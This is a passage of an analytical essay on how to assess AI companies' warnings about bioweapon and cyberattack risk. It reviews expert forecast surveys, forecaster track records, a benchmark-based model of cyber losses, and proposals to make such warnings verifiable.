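The 0.4 percent estimate is for the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how far the same measures would reduce the 1.5 percent. It also assumes that AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and that the law requires firms selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* memo adds that frontier models would have to stay closed, so a strong open-weight model would undermine the estimate.

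In the two middle rows, the median expert rated a good score on a written test as slightly more dangerous than half of non-experts actually being able to make a virus. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts took the test score as a sign of much more than the ability to answer questions.

A reader who isn't sure whether a condition holds can average the two cases. With 60 percent confidence that models have the ability the experts had in mind, the annual risk is 0.6 × 1.5 plus 0.4 × 0.3, or about 1.0 percent. (Strictly, the 0.3 percent already allows for some chance that models would pass the test, so the risk if they had not would be a little lower. The answer hardly changes.)

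#### Does passing the test count?

OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, a result the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the condition has been met, so the estimate should be the full 1.5 percent.

But people who expected this score in the 2030s were probably imagining an AI that would also be better at everything else, and the score came early without those other improvements. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did not clearly outperform novices without it, which also suggests that a high score does not necessarily mean a model gives practical help.

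A later panel gives more direct evidence, because Parry and colleagues asked its 77 forecasters and specialists about the risk in 2028 after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate was still 0.3 percent, even though the question also covered accidents and counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the comparison isn't exact. When 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

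If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, this panel's median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent. So this panel thought a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, while the other had thought a test score would multiply it by five. Success in the laboratory is much closer to the real danger than a test score is, so 1.5 percent looks too high for a test score alone.

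AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues the other way. Only a few hundred people come from top virology programmes, and none has wanted to start a pandemic. If chatbots offer the same skills to hundreds of millions, the chance that one user has both the skill and the intent rises by orders of magnitude. A very small fraction of a huge number can matter, but the argument assumes that access to expert answers gives a person an expert's skill, and the laboratory trial did not find that it does.

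For 2025 models, a weight of 10 to 30 percent on the condition seems more reasonable than 60 percent, and it gives an annual risk of 0.4 to 0.7 percent. The weight should be higher for newer models, but nobody has published the trial that would show how much higher. The choice of expert affects the estimate even more. In the later panel, a quarter of people put the risk at 0.005 percent or below and another quarter at 1 percent or above, a 200-fold difference.

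### How well forecasters have done

Epoch AI has checked 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience of AI, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. One might expect such people to overestimate progress.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
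|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters' largest error on a benchmark was about hacking. Epoch AI thinks one reason was that many of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would bring more scrutiny. Critics now tend to suspect companies of playing up dangerous capabilities instead. Anyone estimating a company's likelihood ratio should consider both possibilities, because if a company sometimes hides dangers, its silence is weaker evidence of safety.

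The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High during the year, but it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI had first applied the High rating as a precaution, so the forecasters may still have been right about how much models could help.

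We can't tell from this how well anyone forecasts catastrophes, because too few have happened to check forecasts against. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an earlier project in which specialists put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. He acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. So a median of 0.3 percent is best read as "well under 1 percent, according to most of the people asked".

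### Forecasts of other disasters

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about a much wider range of harm. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public said 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both saw a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18 percent by then.

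These figures are high partly because the threshold is low. A single train crash could kill 50 people. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or, with no attacker involved, from mistakes that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. So the survey supports the view that AI will probably cause a serious disaster at some point, but not a company's claim that criminals will use its latest model to cause one.

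Experts gave much lower odds when the institute asked about a far more severe event, AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 percent. Anyone who quotes a forecast of "AI catastrophe" should say which of these events they mean.

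The survey's questions about cybercrime are closer to the companies' warnings. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025.

| Year | Forecast losses, slow AI progress | Forecast losses, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts forecast that losses will more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow, so rapid progress accounts for only about half of the increase in the rapid-progress column. They gave a one in four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. All these totals are below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they include only losses that victims report to the FBI. Many respondents expected the increase to come mainly from deepfakes and personalised fraud, not from the exploits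 that made Mythos Preview famous. The forecasts for 2026 will be the first that anyone can check.

### Turning benchmark scores into dollars

Governments and insurers want to know how much damage AI models could cause, but companies publish benchmark scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried to connect the two. It modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It calculated the expected yearly loss from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

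Small improvements add up quickly in a model like this. Take 50 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 percent success rate and $2 million in damage per success. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Suppose AI brings in 20 percent more gangs, lets each make 50 percent more attempts, raises the success rate to 8 percent and adds 10 percent to the damage. The loss is then about $317 million, more than three times as much, although no single factor has even doubled. (These figures are invented too.)

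Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The attacker has to get through every stage. If each of five stages has an 80 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance, it succeeds 59 percent of the time.

Next, the researchers took tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real flaws for which companies had offered rewards), and ranked the tasks by difficulty. They asked experts to imagine that attackers had a model able to solve everything up to a given task, and to estimate each factor in the calculation. Finally, a computer drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total loss.

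#### What the models found

With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. A model that could solve every task on both benchmarks raised the risk considerably further. No single factor explained the increases, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of these estimates. The researchers approached 43 human specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the AI played five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible ones. On the ransomware scenario, where both gave estimates, the people expected much larger increases than the AI did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, the AI's estimates implied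 that using AI would make attackers less dangerous. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that the simulated experts did not reproduce the wide uncertainty in the original figures.

#### The trouble with benchmarks

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to any of the four factors. An expert has to guess what solving a puzzle in a hacking competition implies for the number of active gangs. The largest increase came from the phishing scenario, which the benchmarks hardly test because neither measures how well a model deceives people. The simulated experts relied on what they already knew about AI-written emails.

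The scores also go out of date. In the risk models, the best available performance on Cybench was 55 percent, while Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was 82 percent, though the testing conditions may have differed. A score also leaves out most of what people now know about a model such as Mythos Preview, including how it did on cyber ranges and which flaws it found in real software.

Simple multiplication also doesn't account for how attackers and defenders react to each other. If an attack becomes more profitable, more gangs will try it. As victims lose more money, they will spend more on security, and the easiest targets will run out. The researchers left out any response by defenders and assumed attackers could get round all the safeguards.

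It might therefore be better to show specialists everything known about an AI model and ask how much damage they expect, since they could take all these reactions into account, at least roughly. But two experts who answered $1 billion and $20 billion might have no idea why they disagreed. If they estimated each of the four factors separately, they might discover that they agree about the success rate and differ only about the number of attackers, which someone could then investigate. Locating such disagreements is the best use of these risk models for now. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

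An average loss is also a poor measure of catastrophe. A hundred attacks a year that each cost $1 million have the same expected loss as a one in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that costs $100 billion, but only the second could be the kind of event the companies are warning about. The researchers suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount, and that extreme cases need separate modelling.

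### Questions to ask of any warning

A reader can start by writing the claim in one sentence that includes the model version, the kind of attacker it would help, and a date by which the harm should appear. If the company hasn't supplied these details, the warning may be impossible to prove wrong. The reader can then find the highest of the five steps for which the company offers evidence, and treat everything above it as a forecast.

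| Step | Questions to ask | What the company could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | Could older or rival models pass this test? Could the model have seen the answers? | Scores for other models with the same tools and budget, and the date of the test material |
| Success on real targets | Which defences were off? How many attempts failed? Who has confirmed the result? | Every attempt, including the failures, and a review by people the company didn't choose |
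| Uplift to attackers | Whom did the model help, and what else could they have used? | A trial that assigns people at random to work with or without the model |
| Actual use by attackers | How do investigators know that attackers used this model? Did it make a difference? | Regular counts of serious misuse under fixed definitions, and traces that other defenders can check |
| Catastrophic harm | How much harm, by when, and how likely? | A probability, a deadline and a definition of the harm |

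At every step, it matters whether the company would have published the opposite result, and whether several pieces of evidence come from the same source.

Suppose a company announces that its new model "can shut down hospitals". According to the system card, the model took over a simulated hospital network in four of 20 attempts, with the security software off and the model's safeguards removed. No outsider has repeated the test. A reader can reasonably believe that the model sometimes takes over an undefended simulated network. The claim about hospitals is a forecast about real networks, real criminals and the public version of the model, and the company has offered no evidence on any of them.

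### Making warnings checkable

Companies could answer most of these questions without publishing anything dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for doing this. They propose new rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rules would cover any paper that reports tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or carry out cyberattacks on its own, whatever the results.

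Under their proposal, researchers would list every safety claim in a paper along with the evidence needed to check it. They would also state whether they tested the version that customers use or one with its refusals weakened, whether the test took place offline or in live use, what other software was involved, and how uncertain the result is. Such a statement would have made clear which version of Mythos Preview each evaluator had used.

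Each claim would then fall into one of three levels, depending on who can see the evidence.

| Access to the evidence | When it applies | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing adds no material risk | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Confidential reviewers only | Publishing would be risky, but experts can see the material privately | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
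| Nobody outside | Even private review isn't feasible | Background information, but no claim that a model is above or below a threshold |

The last row is the most useful for judging warnings. A company may have good reasons to show its evidence to no one, but it then has to make a weaker claim. It could say that its staff saw results that worried them, but not that its model has crossed the threshold. The middle level matters most for biology, where much of the evidence has to stay secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest panels of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes who have not worked with the company in the previous five years. They admit that few people are qualified and that many of them have ties to the companies.

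The plan's more basic weakness is that companies don't need a conference to issue a warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in blog posts and a system card, which these rules wouldn't cover. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but newspapers and governments reacted to the Mythos announcement within days, without peer review. Regulators, stock exchanges or large customers would have more power than conferences to require such disclosures.

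Companies could forecast harm in the format of a survey of 272 AI experts reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026). According to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over five years. If a company did this with every major release, readers could see whether it gave catastrophe two points or 20, and whether the number rose with each new product. After enough releases, they could also start to compare its forecasts for the lower levels with what had happened.

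Strict review rules could discourage early warnings, which would do more harm than good if one of those warnings were true. A company that finds something alarming shouldn't have to wait months for a panel to review the evidence. It could publish the warning at once, mark the evidence as unreviewed, and give a date by which outsiders will have reviewed it. If that date passes without a review, readers can treat the warning as less credible.
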